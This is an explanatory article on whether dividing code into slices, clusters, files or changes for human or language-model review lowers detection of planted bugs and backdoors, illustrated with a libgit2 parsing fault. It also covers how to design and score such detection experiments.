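# Measuring whether splitting code into pieces preserves detection of inserted bugs and backdoors

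## Why large code is reviewed in pieces and what may go missing

Code review means reading a program's source code to find its faults. The reviewer may be a colleague of the programmer, an outside auditor or, increasingly, a language model. Review works best on small amounts of code, but modern programs are large. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, and AI systems now add code to many projects faster than people can read it. So most review is done in pieces. A person or a tool divides the code, reviewers read the parts, and the project collects what they find. However, some faults consist of two or more stretches of code that each look harmless alone. Such a fault may go unnoticed if different reviewers read the stretches, or if the same reviewer reads them on different days.

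A *decomposition scheme* is a rule that divides code, or a set of changes to code, into parts for separate review. Each part is a *piece*. Four schemes matter here. A *slice* consists of the statements that can affect, or be affected by, a chosen point in the program, and a tool finds them by tracing outward from that point. A *cluster* is a group of functions or files that depend on one another more than on the rest of the code. *Whole-file review* is cruder, since each piece is a complete file and the boundaries depend on how the programmers organized the project. Many teams rarely divide the codebase and instead use a fourth scheme, reviewing each change as a programmer submits it. The reviewer then sees the altered lines and a little of the code around them.

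People review large code in pieces because their time and attention are limited. Models are limited by their context window (the amount of text they can take in at once), and irrelevant text can also distract them from the part that matters. *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* (Li, Zhang et al., 2026) tested the effect of extra code on two small code models, which had to tell vulnerable functions from safe ones. The models saw either one function alone or the function followed by the raw text of its callers (the functions that call it), its callees (the functions it calls) and the global variables it uses. The extra code never raised accuracy on any of the three datasets. For the model UniXcoder on the dataset PrimeVul, accuracy fell from 56.65% to 54.22%. This is weak evidence about today's AI reviewers, because neither accuracy is far above the 50% expected from guessing, and the experiment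 capped inputs at 1,024 tokens (words or fragments of words), while current models accept many hundreds of times more.

Cost is a more lasting reason to review code in pieces. Lira, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages*, found that adding only a function's direct callers or callees nearly doubled the text a model had to process and the price of the review. The 23,904 functions that Li and colleagues assembled came with 187,170 callees, about eight for each function, and most of those call further functions. Someone therefore has to decide where to stop adding context, and that decision is itself a scheme for splitting the code into pieces.

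### One fault in two files

A fault in libgit2 shows what such a decision can hide. libgit2 is a C library that lets other programs use Git, the system in which most programmers keep the history of their code. When a program fetches code from a server, the two exchange short messages called packets. Each packet begins with four hexadecimal digits that give its length, including the digits themselves, so a packet that begins with 0004 is empty. The Git protocol has no rule for such a packet. OSV's *CVE-2016-10129* (2017), an entry in a public database of vulnerabilities, records that, as a result, anyone who could send an empty packet to a program built on libgit2 could crash it.

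Two files share the work of reading packets. In the file `smart_pkt.c`, the function `git_pkt_parse_line` turns raw text into a packet. It gives its caller a return code, in which zero means success and a negative number means an error, and it also fills in a pointer, which is the memory address of the new packet. For an empty packet the function did this:

```c
if (len == PKT_LEN_SIZE) {
    *head = NULL;
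    *out = line;
    return 0;
}
```

NULL is the value of a pointer that points at nothing. The caller thus received a report of success and no packet. One of the callers is `recv_pkt`, in the file `smart_protocol.c`. Much shortened, its logic ran:

```c
if (error == 0)
    break;
/* ... */
pkt_type = pkt->type;
```

Here `error` holds the parser's return code, and `break` leaves the loop that waits for a packet. The last line reads the packet's type through the pointer, so the program normally crashes if the pointer is NULL.

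Suppose one reviewer gets `smart_pkt.c` and another gets `smart_protocol.c`. The reviewer of `smart_pkt.c` sees a branch that returns success together with NULL. Lira and colleagues, who use this fault as their motivating example, point out that the function itself never reads through the NULL pointer, and that NULL may be a deliberate signal which the callers know how to handle. Other code in the file supports the charitable reading, since the function that disposes of packets first checks for NULL and returns quietly if it finds it. But a comment just above the branch in libgit2's parser read "How do we deal with empty lines?" An alert reviewer would stop at the comment and want to know what the callers do, but the file doesn't show that.

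The reviewer of `smart_protocol.c` sees ordinary C. The function checks the return code before it uses the pointer, and by common convention a successful return means the output is safe to use. A second check would look redundant. The reviewer would have to read the body of the parser to see that the convention fails for one kind of packet.

This reviewer could catch the fault by reporting every pointer that the code uses without a test for NULL, but would also raise false alarms. In libgit2's `smart_protocol.c`, four functions call the parser directly, and all four use the packet, or pass it to a function that uses it, without such a test. Three more functions get their packets from `recv_pkt` and also read them untested, but this fault cannot reach them because `recv_pkt` would already have crashed. If the parser had always supplied a packet on success, the reviewer would have reported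 the same lines and been wrong about all of them. Any count of faults found therefore has to be compared with the number of false alarms.

The fault lies in the combination of the parser and the calling code. Steinhardt (2017), who repaired it, explained in *smart_pkt*, the note attached to the repair, that the parser indicated success without returning a packet and that the calling code did not always handle this. The repair makes the parser return an error for an empty packet.

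A fault that a reviewer can recognise only by combining code from two or more functions, files or changes is a *spanning fault*. Whether a given scheme hides it is a further matter, and for the libgit2 fault the four schemes differ:

- Whole-file review separates the two halves.
- A slice traced backwards from the line that reads `pkt->type` brings in the parser's branch if the slicing tool follows calls into other files, and omits it if the tool stops at the edge of the function.
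- Clustering would probably keep the two files together, since one calls the other so often, though a limit on the size of clusters could part them.
- Review of separate changes depends on history. If the parser and its caller arrived in different changes, each reviewer saw one half.

A fault is *co-located* under a splitting scheme when one piece contains all the code needed to recognise the fault. The same fault can be co-located under one scheme and split under another.

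A fault can span several functions even when its repair changes only one, so counting the files or functions that a repair changed does not work as a way to identify spanning faults. Li and colleagues took two counterexamples from PrimeVul, a dataset whose makers kept only repairs that altered a single function. In the first, from the database system MariaDB, the repair changed one line so that a function that had always reported an expression as constant now checked first. Nothing in the function shows why the old result was dangerous. The query optimiser relied on that result when it moved conditions from one part of a query to another, and could then crash. In the second, a short function in a Linux driver released a lock on whatever object it received. The function looks correct until one finds the error-handling code elsewhere that calls it with no object. The libgit2 fault is similar,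 because a change to the parser's branch was enough to stop the crash.

### Why experimenters plant faults

Measuring whether splitting code hides faults requires counting the faults that reviewers miss, but real code does not come with a list of its faults. In the same libgit2 file, `smart_pkt.c`, the repair for empty packets was released in January 2017. According to libgit2's security page, a release in August 2018 fixed a fault that let the parser read past the end of one type of packet, and a release in October 2018 fixed similar faults for three more types. These later faults were in old functions. If a researcher had run a review experiment on the file in the spring of 2017, using the known vulnerabilities as the answer key, reporting one of these faults would have counted as a false alarm, and missing all of them would not have lowered a reviewer's score.

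Experimenters can avoid this problem with *planted faults*, which are bugs or backdoors they put into code on purpose so that they know what reviewers should find. The *detection rate*, also called recall, is the share of planted faults that reviewers correctly identify. If an experimenter plants 50 faults and reviewers identify 30, the detection rate is 60% and the reviewers missed exactly 20. The code's own unknown bugs do not affect this rate, but they do affect the count of false alarms, because a reviewer may report a real fault that nobody planted.

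The case for planting bugs was familiar in research on automatic bug-finding tools well before language models began reviewing code. In *LAVA*, a 2016 paper on inserting bugs automatically, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues complained that researchers usually judged a tool by what it found, which left them unable to measure how much it missed. Collections of old, real bugs were little help, because they were slow to assemble (one set of just fourteen well-documented bugs took about six months) and because published bugs go stale once toolmakers can train on them. The second problem is more serious now. An experimenter could plant the libgit2 fault in a current version of the library by putting the old branch back, but a language model may well have read the vulnerability record, the repair and the explanation during training, and would then be remembering the fault rather than detecting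 it.

Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues also required that every planted bug come with an input that triggers it. Such an input, or a program that does the same job, is called a *proof of concept* (PoC). For the libgit2 fault, a server reply containing an empty packet would work. A PoC shows that the fault is real, which matters a good deal for spanning faults. An experimenter who edits one file may believe the edit creates a vulnerability when a check in another file makes it harmless. Reviewers would then lose marks for failing to report a fault that does not exist.

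### Accidents and backdoors

The libgit2 fault appears to have been an accident. The comment above the branch suggests that the programmer had not decided what to do and moved on. A *backdoor* is a fault that somebody inserts deliberately to give someone unauthorised access or control. The libgit2 fault would not have been a backdoor even if it had been deliberate, because OSV rates it as a threat to availability only, meaning an attacker could stop the program but could not read or alter its data.

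Intent matters when code is reviewed in pieces because it affects where the parts of a fault lie. Programmers don't choose where the parts of an accidental bug fall, so only some of these bugs span two pieces, and the proportion can be estimated from enough examples. An attacker can choose where to put the parts of a backdoor. If the attacker knows or can guess that reviewers will see one file or one change at a time, the proportion among accidental bugs doesn't predict where those parts will be. A way of splitting code could preserve detection of nearly all accidental bugs and still fail against one attacker who had studied it. Evidence about bugs therefore applies only partly to backdoors, and researchers who run experiments on backdoors need to state how much the attacker knew about how the code would be split.

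### What an experiment has to compare

The question is whether the detection rate for the same faults falls when the code is divided, and whether it falls more for spanning faults than for the rest. The comparison needs the same faults because some are much harder to detect than others. If one group of reviewers gets files with easy faults and another gets slices with hard ones, the difference in their scores doesn't show whether slicing affects detection. The better experiments therefore use paired comparisons, which test the same faults under each scheme.

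The second half of the question is needed because an overall detection rate can hide the loss. In an invented example, an experimenter plants 100 faults, 20 of which span more than one piece. Reviewers who see all the relevant code together find 48 of the 80 ordinary faults and 12 of the 20 spanning ones, or 60% of each kind. Reviewers who see the code in pieces read each piece more closely and find 52 of the ordinary faults but only 4 of the spanning ones. The overall rate falls only from 60% to 56%, which might seem acceptable for making the work manageable. But the rate for spanning faults falls from 60% to 20%, while the rate for ordinary faults rises to 65%. With fewer spanning faults in the sample, the overall rate could have risen.

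## What a slice, a cluster and a whole file each contain

Each scheme has a rule for what goes into its pieces, so a reader can predict which spanning faults it will split between pieces. Slicing selects lines by how the program computes its values, regardless of where they appear in the code.

### Slicing a ten-line program

The invented program below handles one withdrawal at a cash machine. The bank charges a fee of 2 on withdrawals above 100 and counts how many withdrawals the customer makes each day.

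```
 1  balance = stored_balance()
 2  amount = requested_amount()
 3  fee = 0
 4  count = withdrawals_today()
 5  if amount > 100:
 6      fee = 2
 7  balance = balance - amount - fee
 8  count = count + 1
 9  print(balance)
10  print(count)
```

Suppose a programmer wants to know how the program computes the balance on line 9. *Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) calls a statement and one or more variables, here line 9 and `balance`, a *slicing criterion*. A slice for that criterion is a program made by deleting zero or more statements from the original. Whenever the original finishes on an input, the slice must also finish and give the chosen variables the same values at the chosen statement. Every program is a slice of itself by this definition, but only short slices are useful.

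A tool finds a slice by following two kinds of dependence backwards. A line has a *data dependence* on an earlier line if it uses a value that the earlier line may have set and that no line in between has overwritten. It has a *control dependence* on a condition that decides whether it runs. Line 9 uses `balance`, which line 7 set. Line 7 uses the old balance from line 1, the amount from line 2, and a fee from line 3 or line 6. Line 6 runs only if the condition on line 5 holds, so the slice also includes line 5. Line 5 uses only the amount, so it adds no further lines. The slice consists of lines 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9. A slice for `count` on line 10 consists of lines 4, 8 and 10.

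These are backward slices. A forward slice contains everything a given line can affect. For `amount` on line 2, that is lines 2, 5, 6, 7 and 9. A reviewer who has found a dangerous operation can use a backward slice to see what feeds it, while a forward slice suits one who starts from an input an attacker controls. In *Program Slicing*, Binkley and Gallagher give the full modern name for Weiser's original kind as "executable backward static slices". "Static" means that the tool analyzes the program's text without running it.

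Weiser also proved that no algorithm can find the shortest slice of every program. One branch of a program might run arbitrary code and then set `x` to 1, while the other branch sets `x` to 2. If the arbitrary code never finishes, the line that sets `x` to 1 never runs, so the shortest slice for `x` omits it. Otherwise, the slice needs that line. An algorithm that always found the shortest slice could therefore tell whether any given code finishes, which is the halting problem and which no algorithm can solve.

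Slicing tools include every line that might matter, so their slices contain many unneeded lines. *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007) covered all the slices of 43 programs, the largest of which had 136,000 lines. Even with the most precise slicer in the study, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. At that rate, slices of a 90,000-line program would average almost 30,000 lines, which is too long for anyone to review carefully.

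### Slices that follow calls

The cash machine program has no procedures (functions) of its own, but to catch a spanning fault, a slice has to continue from one procedure into the next. In *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs* (1990), Horwitz, Reps and Binkley represented the whole program as a *system dependence graph*, in which every statement is a node and arrows represent data and control dependences. Each procedure has its own graph, and more arrows connect these graphs wherever one procedure calls another. One runs from the call to the start of the called procedure, and others represent the values passed in and out. In libgit2, one of these would represent the NULL pointer passed from the parser back to `recv_pkt`. To compute a slice, the tool collects every node that has a path of arrows to the criterion.

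This goes wrong when two procedures call the same third one. Horwitz and colleagues' example program adds the numbers from 1 to 10. Its main loop passes a running sum and a counter to a procedure, A, which calls Add to add the counter to the sum and then calls Increment to raise the counter by one. Increment also calls Add. A backward search for what affects the counter at the end of Increment therefore goes into Add. If the search then leaves Add through every place that calls it, it also reaches the line in A that updates the sum, and the sum enters the slice. But the sum never affects the counter, because a call to Add from A returns to A, not to Increment. Weiser's algorithm did not account for this and produced the entire program as the slice.

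Horwitz and colleagues solved the problem by first working out, for each call, which inputs can affect which outputs, and adding these dependences to the graph as shortcuts across the call. The search then takes two passes. The first moves from the criterion's procedure up to its callers, using the shortcuts instead of going down into other procedures. The second starts from everything the first found and goes down into called procedures, but never back up. The sum then drops out of the slice. *An empirical study of static program slice size* found that slices are 50% larger when the slicer ignores which call it came from.

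Horwitz and colleagues also dropped the requirement that a slice run as a program. This doesn't matter for review, since a reviewer only has to read the slice. When some of the code is unavailable, for instance in a closed library, Weiser assumed that the missing code uses and changes every outside variable it can reach. This assumption keeps the slice from missing relevant code but makes it even larger.

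### Missing checks and the choice of criterion

Suppose the bank allows only three withdrawals a day. The cash machine program should then subtract the money only if `count` is below 3, but it has no such check. The slice for the balance contains a fee and a subtraction, and the slice for the count contains an increment, all of them correct. If the check had been there, line 7 would have had a control dependence on it, which would have brought line 4 into the slice for the balance. Without the check, the two halves stay in separate slices. The fault is co-located in the file, where a reviewer may well wonder why the program counts withdrawals but only prints the count.

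Slices do better with missing checks that any experienced reviewer would expect. If a slice shows a length passing from the network to a memory copy without a bounds check, the reviewer can suspect a bug without seeing the rest of the program. But the three-withdrawal limit is specific to this bank, and the only hint of it lies outside the slice for the balance.

A slice also depends on choosing the right criterion. A programmer who is debugging can start from a failure, but a reviewer usually has none and needs a general rule. When Weiser sliced 19 compilers written by students, he used every statement that produced output as a criterion. In a typical compiler, a few statements fell into no slice. Most of these belonged to loops that computed statistics the program never printed, or to stubs, which are placeholder procedures that return immediately. These omissions were harmless, but an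 unfinished security check may also be a stub, and a reviewer who read only the slices would not see it.

Security tools usually start from risky operations instead. Lekssays (2026), in *Bridging Code Property Graphs and Language Models for Program Analysis*, describes codebadger, a tool that lets a language model request slices and other analyses. In one trial, a model audited GGML, a numerical computing library with 8,667 functions. Rather than read them all, it used codebadger to find 54 places that allocate memory and more than 300 potentially dangerous operations, then examined the code around them. This works as long as the search patterns match the dangerous code. Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, note that programmers often wrap risky calls in their own functions, which makes the calls harder to find. In libgit2, the fatal line only reads a field through a pointer.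 A list of dangerous library calls would not lead to it, and starting a slice at every pointer read would produce too many slices to review.

To shrink oversized slices, Sridharan, Fink and Bodík (2007), in *Thin Slicing*, kept only the statements that compute or copy the value in question. They dropped the conditions that control whether those statements run and the code that makes two pointers lead to the same object. In the cash machine program, the thin slice for the balance omits line 5, so the reader sees that the fee may be 0 or 2 but not what determines which.

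This works rather well for debugging. Sridharan and colleagues took Java programs with planted bugs and simulated a programmer who starts at the failure and reads outwards along the dependences. The simulated programmer had to inspect 3.3 times as many statements to reach the bugs with ordinary slices as with thin ones. Neither kind of slice was useful for 6 of the 19 bugs. Five of those six were in a security library, where the failing test compared a computed hash (a short fingerprint of some data) with the expected one. Almost all the hashing code affects that result, so slicing does little to narrow the search. The experiment also favoured slicing by excluding bugs made by deleting a write to an object's field, because those deletions left no obvious trace in the surrounding code.

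Thin slices look less suitable for security review, since many security checks are conditions. Sridharan and colleagues report that the conditions that mattered in their tasks were nearly always close to a line in the slice, where a programmer browsing the source would see them. But a model that receives only the slice can't see the surrounding source. Their simulation also can't show whether a reader would recognise the bug on reaching it. Testing that would require trials with people.

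### What clusters and files lose

A clustering tool starts from a graph of the links between files or functions. Take an invented online shop with six files and the following numbers of calls between them:

| Pair of files | Calls between them |
|---|---|
| `cart` and `price` | 7 |
| `login` and `session` | 6 |
| `session` and `account` | 5 |
| `cart` and `pay` | 5 |
| `price` and `pay` | 4 |
| `login` and `account` | 3 |
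| `session` and `pay` | 1 |
| `account` and `cart` | 1 |

A simple algorithm starts with each of the six files in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups with the most calls between them. Suppose a cluster can hold at most three files. First `cart` and `price` merge. The file `pay` has 5 + 4 = 9 calls to or from this new group, more than any other pair has, so it joins next and the cluster is full. Then `login` and `session` merge, and `account` joins them with 5 + 3 = 8 calls. Only 2 of the 32 calls, or about 6%, now cross between the clusters. Reviewing the six files separately would cut all 32. Without the size limit, the algorithm would also merge the two clusters, which would cut no calls but leave the reviewer with all six files at once.

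The clusters could hide more than 6% of the spanning faults. The single call between `pay` and `session` might be the one that checks whether the customer is logged in. Suppose the function in `session` returns 0 for no login, 1 for a valid login and 2 for an expired one, and `pay` accepts anything other than 0. Each file makes sense by itself, but together they let a customer pay on an expired login. One call is enough to check access, so the number of calls between two files is a poor measure of how much the security of one depends on the other. The problem may be worst in well-organised programs, because their programmers try to keep the connections between unrelated parts few and narrow, and a clustering algorithm cuts at those connections. A call graph also omits some links, such as those between files that communicate through a database.

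Whole files lose the most links, but they keep things that slices leave out, such as comments, which don't affect any value. In libgit2, the best clue in the parser's file was the comment where a developer asked how to deal with empty lines. A file also includes a function's neighbours, and a reviewer who has just read nine functions that check a length before using it is likely to notice a tenth that doesn't. A file doesn't include callers, definitions and settings that are elsewhere. The same logic may be in one large file in one project and in ten small files in another, so a result for whole-file review in one project may not apply to the other.

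### Errors made by slicers

All of this assumes that the slicing tool finds the dependences that exist. Chang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SLICEMATE* by having people mark the correct slices in Java and Python programs. Two hundred of the programs came from real projects and averaged 2,106 statements. JavaSlicer, which builds a system dependence graph, found 37% of the statements that belonged in the slices of the real Java programs, and Joern found 19% in the real Python programs. Slices from traditional tools covered four functions on average, while the correct slices covered six, so these tools seem to miss dependences where one function calls another, which is also where spanning faults lie.

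One ordinary reason is that a Java program can choose a procedure by its name while it runs, and Sridharan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis may miss such calls. Some tools also stop early on purpose. When codebadger traces data from inputs to dangerous operations, it stops collecting paths at a set maximum, because a large program can have far too many.

Slicers built on language models make different errors. Chang and colleagues' own tool, SliceMate, has the model GPT-4o draft a slice, look for missing and superfluous lines, and repair the draft. It found about two thirds of the correct statements in the real programs. Only 6% of its Java slices and 2% of its Python slices were exactly right, though none of the other tools got a single one exactly right. Chang and colleagues also measured how often a slice contained every buggy statement of a known, real bug:

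| Slicer | Java bugs | Python bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Joern | 35% | 11% |
| JavaSlicer | 70% | not applicable |
| NS-Slicer Pro | 83% | 60% |
| SliceMate | 84% | 71% |

NS-Slicer Pro is a small trained model that accepts or rejects each statement separately. It almost matches SliceMate on Java, but its slices averaged 1,034 statements when about 112 were essential.

These percentages are the closest measure here of how often slices co-locate faults, but they may overstate it for two reasons. First, in the benchmark that Chang and colleagues built from the same bug collections, each slice started from the assertion in a failing test, which a reviewer looking for unknown faults doesn't have. Second, a slice may contain every buggy statement but lack the code that shows why the statement is wrong. For example, a slice containing only the parser's branch in libgit2 would have counted as a success.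 On the other hand, reviewers of a whole program would get many slices, any of which might contain the fault.

In *SLICEFORMER*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested much shorter programs, around 20 to 25 lines long. GPT-5, told to reason step by step, produced an exactly correct slice for 14% of the Java programs and 13% of the Python ones. A much smaller model they trained for slicing scored 92% and 83%. One wrong word fails the whole slice under this measure, and GPT-5 still identified about 60% of the Java dependences. The correct answers came from slicing tools, so the trained model's score shows how well it imitates those tools, including any mistakes they make. GPT-5 dates from 2025, so its score is a poor guide to how the best current models would perform.

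He and colleagues give examples of errors that are more worrying for review than the scores. One model added two irrelevant assignments to a slice. Another replaced a variable's name with a word that was not in the program, and a third extended an arithmetic expression into nonsense. A reviewer of such a slice could report a fault in code that nobody wrote, or miss a real fault because the model had removed it. He and colleagues reduce the problem by restricting their model to words and symbols from the original program. A tool could also ask the model for line numbers and copy those lines itself, but neither measure restores lines that the model left out.

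### A simple model of co-location

One can put these considerations into a formula. Let *c* be the share of faults that are co-located in at least one piece, *p*₁ the detection rate for those faults, and *p*₀ the detection rate for the rest. Then

detection rate = *c*·*p*₁ + (1 − *c*)·*p*₀

The rate *p*₀ is normally above zero, because half a fault may already look odd. The numbers in the following table are invented:

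| Scheme | *c* | *p*₁ | *p*₀ | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole files | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 34% |
| Clusters | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 40% |
| Slices, criteria fit the faults | 0.85 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 61% |
| Slices, criteria fit badly | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 28% |

Slices have the higher *p*₁ here because we assume reviewers do better with less irrelevant code. With well-chosen criteria, slicing detects the most faults by a wide margin. With badly chosen criteria it detects the fewest, even though reviewers are just as good at finding the faults that the slices do contain. With these numbers, slicing detects fewer faults than clusters when *c* is below 0.50, and fewer than whole files when *c* is below 0.40. An experimenter who picks each criterion knowing where the fault is therefore measures something close to *p*₁ and learns almost nothing about *c*.

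The model assumes that a fault is either co-located or not, but a piece may contain most of a fault, or a comment that gives it away. The model also treats all co-located faults as equally hard to detect. In the table, clusters co-locate 15 more faults in every hundred than files do, and all 15 span files. If reviewers find only 30% of these even with all the code in front of them, the detection rate for clusters is 37% rather than 40%. Larger pieces may also lower *p*₁ for the other faults, since there is more to read. At the extreme, a single piece containing the whole program has a *c* of 1 and perhaps a very low *p*₁.

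Slices overlap, so the formula works only if *p*₁ means the chance that at least one reading finds the fault. If two slices contain the same fault and each reading independently has a 50% chance of finding it, *p*₁ is 75%. The formula doesn't count the time the extra readings take or the extra false alarms they can raise. It also assumes that reviewers of different pieces don't share their findings, though sharing them could raise *p*₀ considerably. The value of *c* depends on the collection of faults, and it is zero for a backdoor whose parts an adversary has deliberately placed in different pieces.

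## How to test whether splitting code lowers detection

In a paired comparison, each planted fault is reviewed twice, once in code split by the method being tested and once in whole code or code split by another method. The same language model can do both reviews if each starts in a new conversation. People remember faults they have already found, so one group of human reviewers gets fault A in whole files and fault B in pieces, and another group gets the reverse.

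The splitting scheme should be the only difference between the two reviews. In *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026) had four models search a production codebase for vulnerabilities. With a fuller prompt and a map of which functions call which, the three weaker models found 20% to 86% more, weighted by severity, and the strongest found 2% more. Galea Curmi and Wilde point out that the prompt and the map changed together, so the gain can't be attributed to the map alone. The variation between models also suggests that a result for one model may not hold for another.

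Reviewers must also spend the same total effort on the split code as on the unsplit code. When each piece is read separately, a fault that touches three pieces gets three chances to be caught, as Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) acknowledge about their own test of divided changes in *PRWeaver*. The experimenter can hold total hours equal for people and total tokens equal for models. The total must cover the whole codebase, not just the piece with the fault. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan (2025) gave OpenAI's model o3 the 3,300 lines of code behind one command of ksmbd, a file server inside the Linux kernel, and o3 found a known bug there in 8 of 100 runs. With the code for every command, about 12,000 lines, it found the bug in 1 of 100. But a reviewer who didn't know which command had the bug would have to read a piece for each command, and every piece would repeat the shared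 code that handles connections. With total tokens held equal, the advantage of the small piece is therefore probably less than eight to one.

A single run isn't enough. If Heelan had run each input only once, there would have been a 91% chance of missing the bug on both. Galea Curmi and Wilde ran everything twice, and an average run contained only 68% to 91% of the findings that the same model made across both runs. In an example from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), running every question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. The remaining variance comes from the choice of questions, so after a few runs the money is better spent on testing more faults.

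To measure the remaining noise, one can review the whole files twice and compare the two rounds as if they used different schemes, since any difference between them is noise. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of null test to compare two samples from the same model as if they came from different models.

### Clean code and false alarms

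A detection rate is hard to interpret unless the test also includes clean code. Lira and colleagues gave their models only vulnerable functions, so a model that always answered "vulnerable" would have scored 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored about 98% whether it was given a function alone, with its callers or with its callees. Its explanations of the flaws were mostly right, but the experiment didn't measure how often it would wrongly flag clean functions.

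The best control is the same code with the fault repaired. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an April 2026 post from the security company AISLE, Fort showed eight models a function from the FreeBSD operating system that could write past the end of a buffer. All eight found the fault. After a reader objected that one of the models also raised an alarm on the repaired function, Fort tested six models three times on each version. They were right in all 18 runs on the faulty version but wrong in 12 of the 18 on the repaired one.

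Splitting code gives a reviewer more chances to raise a false alarm, so false-alarm rates per piece and per file are not directly comparable. Suppose a reviewer wrongly flags 2% of clean pieces and a codebase has 50 of them. If the alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the same code is reviewed as 10 whole files, the reviewer could wrongly flag 9.6% of clean files and still have the same chance of raising at least one alarm. The whole-file rate is almost five times higher, although either review produces about one false alarm per codebase on average. Experimenters should therefore report false alarms per codebase or per thousand lines, as well as per piece.

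Alarms are rarely independent. A reviewer of libgit2 who flags every function that uses a pointer without checking it first would flag several functions for the same reason. This clustering lowers the chance of at least one alarm but doesn't change the average number, which better predicts how much time the alarms will waste.

Someone also has to check whether each alarm on a clean piece points to a real fault that wasn't planted, and some alarms will stay unresolved. Galea Curmi and Wilde counted unresolved reports together with the wrong ones. This may overstate the false alarms, but it means a reviewer can't look more accurate by making vague claims.

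### What counts as finding a fault

An experimenter has to decide which reviewer responses count as detecting the bug. For example, a reviewer of libgit2's parser might flag the file as dangerous, point to the branch that returns success without a packet, explain that callers will then dereference a NULL pointer, or write a fix that prevents the crash.

Giving reviewers credit for flagging a faulty piece, without requiring them to identify the fault, rewards guessing. A reviewer who flags 40% of pieces at random will get credit for 40% of the faults that lie in one piece. If a fault spans two pieces and a flag on either counts, the same reviewer will get credit for 64%. This biases the comparison in favour of splitting for the faults that splitting is most likely to hide.

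Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how far such credit can mislead in *From Verdict to Diagnosis*. Their benchmark, MalPR-Bench, has 89 pull requests (proposed sets of changes) that introduce a vulnerability or leave one open, and 50 harmless ones as controls. They made many of the bad requests by undoing part of a published security repair, and used the complete repair as the control. For each bad request, they wrote a rubric that lists the flaw the reviewer should name, acceptable descriptions of it, the code evidence that establishes it, and other complaints that earn no credit. They finalized each rubric before grading. Two language models then graded the reviews without being told which tool had written them, and people settled the disagreements.

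On 31 of the bad requests, Chen and colleagues compared CodeRabbit, a widely used commercial reviewer, with PRGuard, a tool of their own that here ran on a DeepSeek model:

| Credit given for | CodeRabbit | PRGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the request | 24 | 22 |
| Naming the flaw | 16 | 22 |
| Naming it with the right evidence | 16 | 20 |
| Blocking, naming and evidence together | 16 | 19 |

CodeRabbit blocked eight pull requests for reasons other than the vulnerability. In one, a user could resume another project's saved session because unchanged code looked up the session without checking who owned it. CodeRabbit blocked that request because of how it displayed a secret, so a maintainer who fixed only that complaint would have merged the vulnerability. The comparison between the tools probably favours PRGuard, because it had discovered 12 of the 31 flaws itself when running on another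 model. This doesn't affect the gap between CodeRabbit's own two scores.

Chen and colleagues also recorded where the evidence for each flaw was. CodeRabbit named 16 of the 24 flaws that a reviewer could establish from the files the request touched, and none of the seven that needed evidence from elsewhere. At least four of those seven involved a missing check, and CodeRabbit named only 3 of the 14 flaws of that kind overall. There are too few cases to tell whether it missed the seven because of where the evidence was or because of the type of flaw. Access to the rest of the code did not solve the problem. A Codex agent (OpenAI's coding tool) that could search the whole repository reviewed three requests whose flaws can be found only by comparing the change with similar code that no call or import connects to it. The agent blocked the request in four of six runs but never named the flaw.

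The choice of credit can even change how much context seems to matter. On 19 requests, PRGuard with the model GPT-5.5 named 13 flaws when it saw only the changed lines and 14 with its full search of the surrounding code. The number it supported with the right evidence rose from 6 to 12. An experimenter who gave credit for naming would conclude that the surrounding code hardly helps, and one who required evidence would conclude that it doubles detection. (The full version also differed in other ways, so the surrounding code may not deserve all the credit.)

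Scoring reviewers on whether they name the faulty line is easy to automate, but some bugs have no single faulty line, because a check is missing or the fault spans several pieces of code. In libgit2, for example, the parser's `return 0` and the caller's use of `pkt->type` would both be fair answers. A reviewer can also point to the right line for the wrong reason, so explanations are better evidence. *Mono* (2025) had a judge compare each model's explanation with the known root cause and check for false alarms on the repaired version. The best of 13 models by this standard, DeepSeek-R1, judged 47% of the faulty and repaired pairs correctly.

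A computer can check whether a repair stops the PoC by running the PoC before and after the repair, so this test needs no judge. But a repair may stop one attack without fixing the fault. If a reviewer of libgit2 added a test for NULL to `recv_pkt`, a PoC that went through `recv_pkt` would stop working, but the other three functions that call the parser directly would still be exposed. This seems to be common. *P2Patch* (Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues, 2026) used one AI agent to repair known vulnerabilities and another to attack the repairs. In 41% of runs, the attacker found a different working exploit for the same vulnerability after the repair had blocked the first. *P2Patch* therefore scores the final repairs with exploits that neither agent has seen. It also treats a program that fails to build or times out as inconclusive, because a broken program can't be attacked and would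 otherwise pass for a repaired one.

Automatic scoring by static analysis, which searches code for suspicious patterns without running it, has larger errors. In *A.S.E 2.0* (2026), static analysis and PoCs disagreed on 36.8% of 28,984 pieces of AI-written code, and different methods of supplying context to the model scored better under each.

The best main measure is probably whether the reviewer can explain how the fault works. A reviewer who sees half of a fault that spans two pieces may well flag it or point to one of its lines, but can explain it only by seeing or correctly guessing the other half. If reviewers are allowed to edit the code, whether they can repair the fault is a good extra check.

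### Oracle pieces

Fort gave the models an *oracle piece*, a piece chosen by an experimenter who knows where the fault is. In this case it was a function Fort had picked because it was vulnerable. An oracle piece tests the reader (*p*₁ in the co-location model) and not the scheme, because the scheme was not used to select it. Fort acknowledges this, describing the tests as showing what models can do once a good system has isolated the code. Such a system would first have to find that function among the many thousands in an operating system.

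Heelan tried to avoid the problem by using only pieces that a tool could have produced. Each piece contained the function that handles a command, the functions it calls, the functions those call, and so on to a fixed depth. Any tool can follow that rule, but Heelan used knowledge of the bug to set the depth, choosing three levels because they were enough to include it. A tool set to a depth of two would have produced a smaller piece that lacked some of the code needed to recognise the bug.

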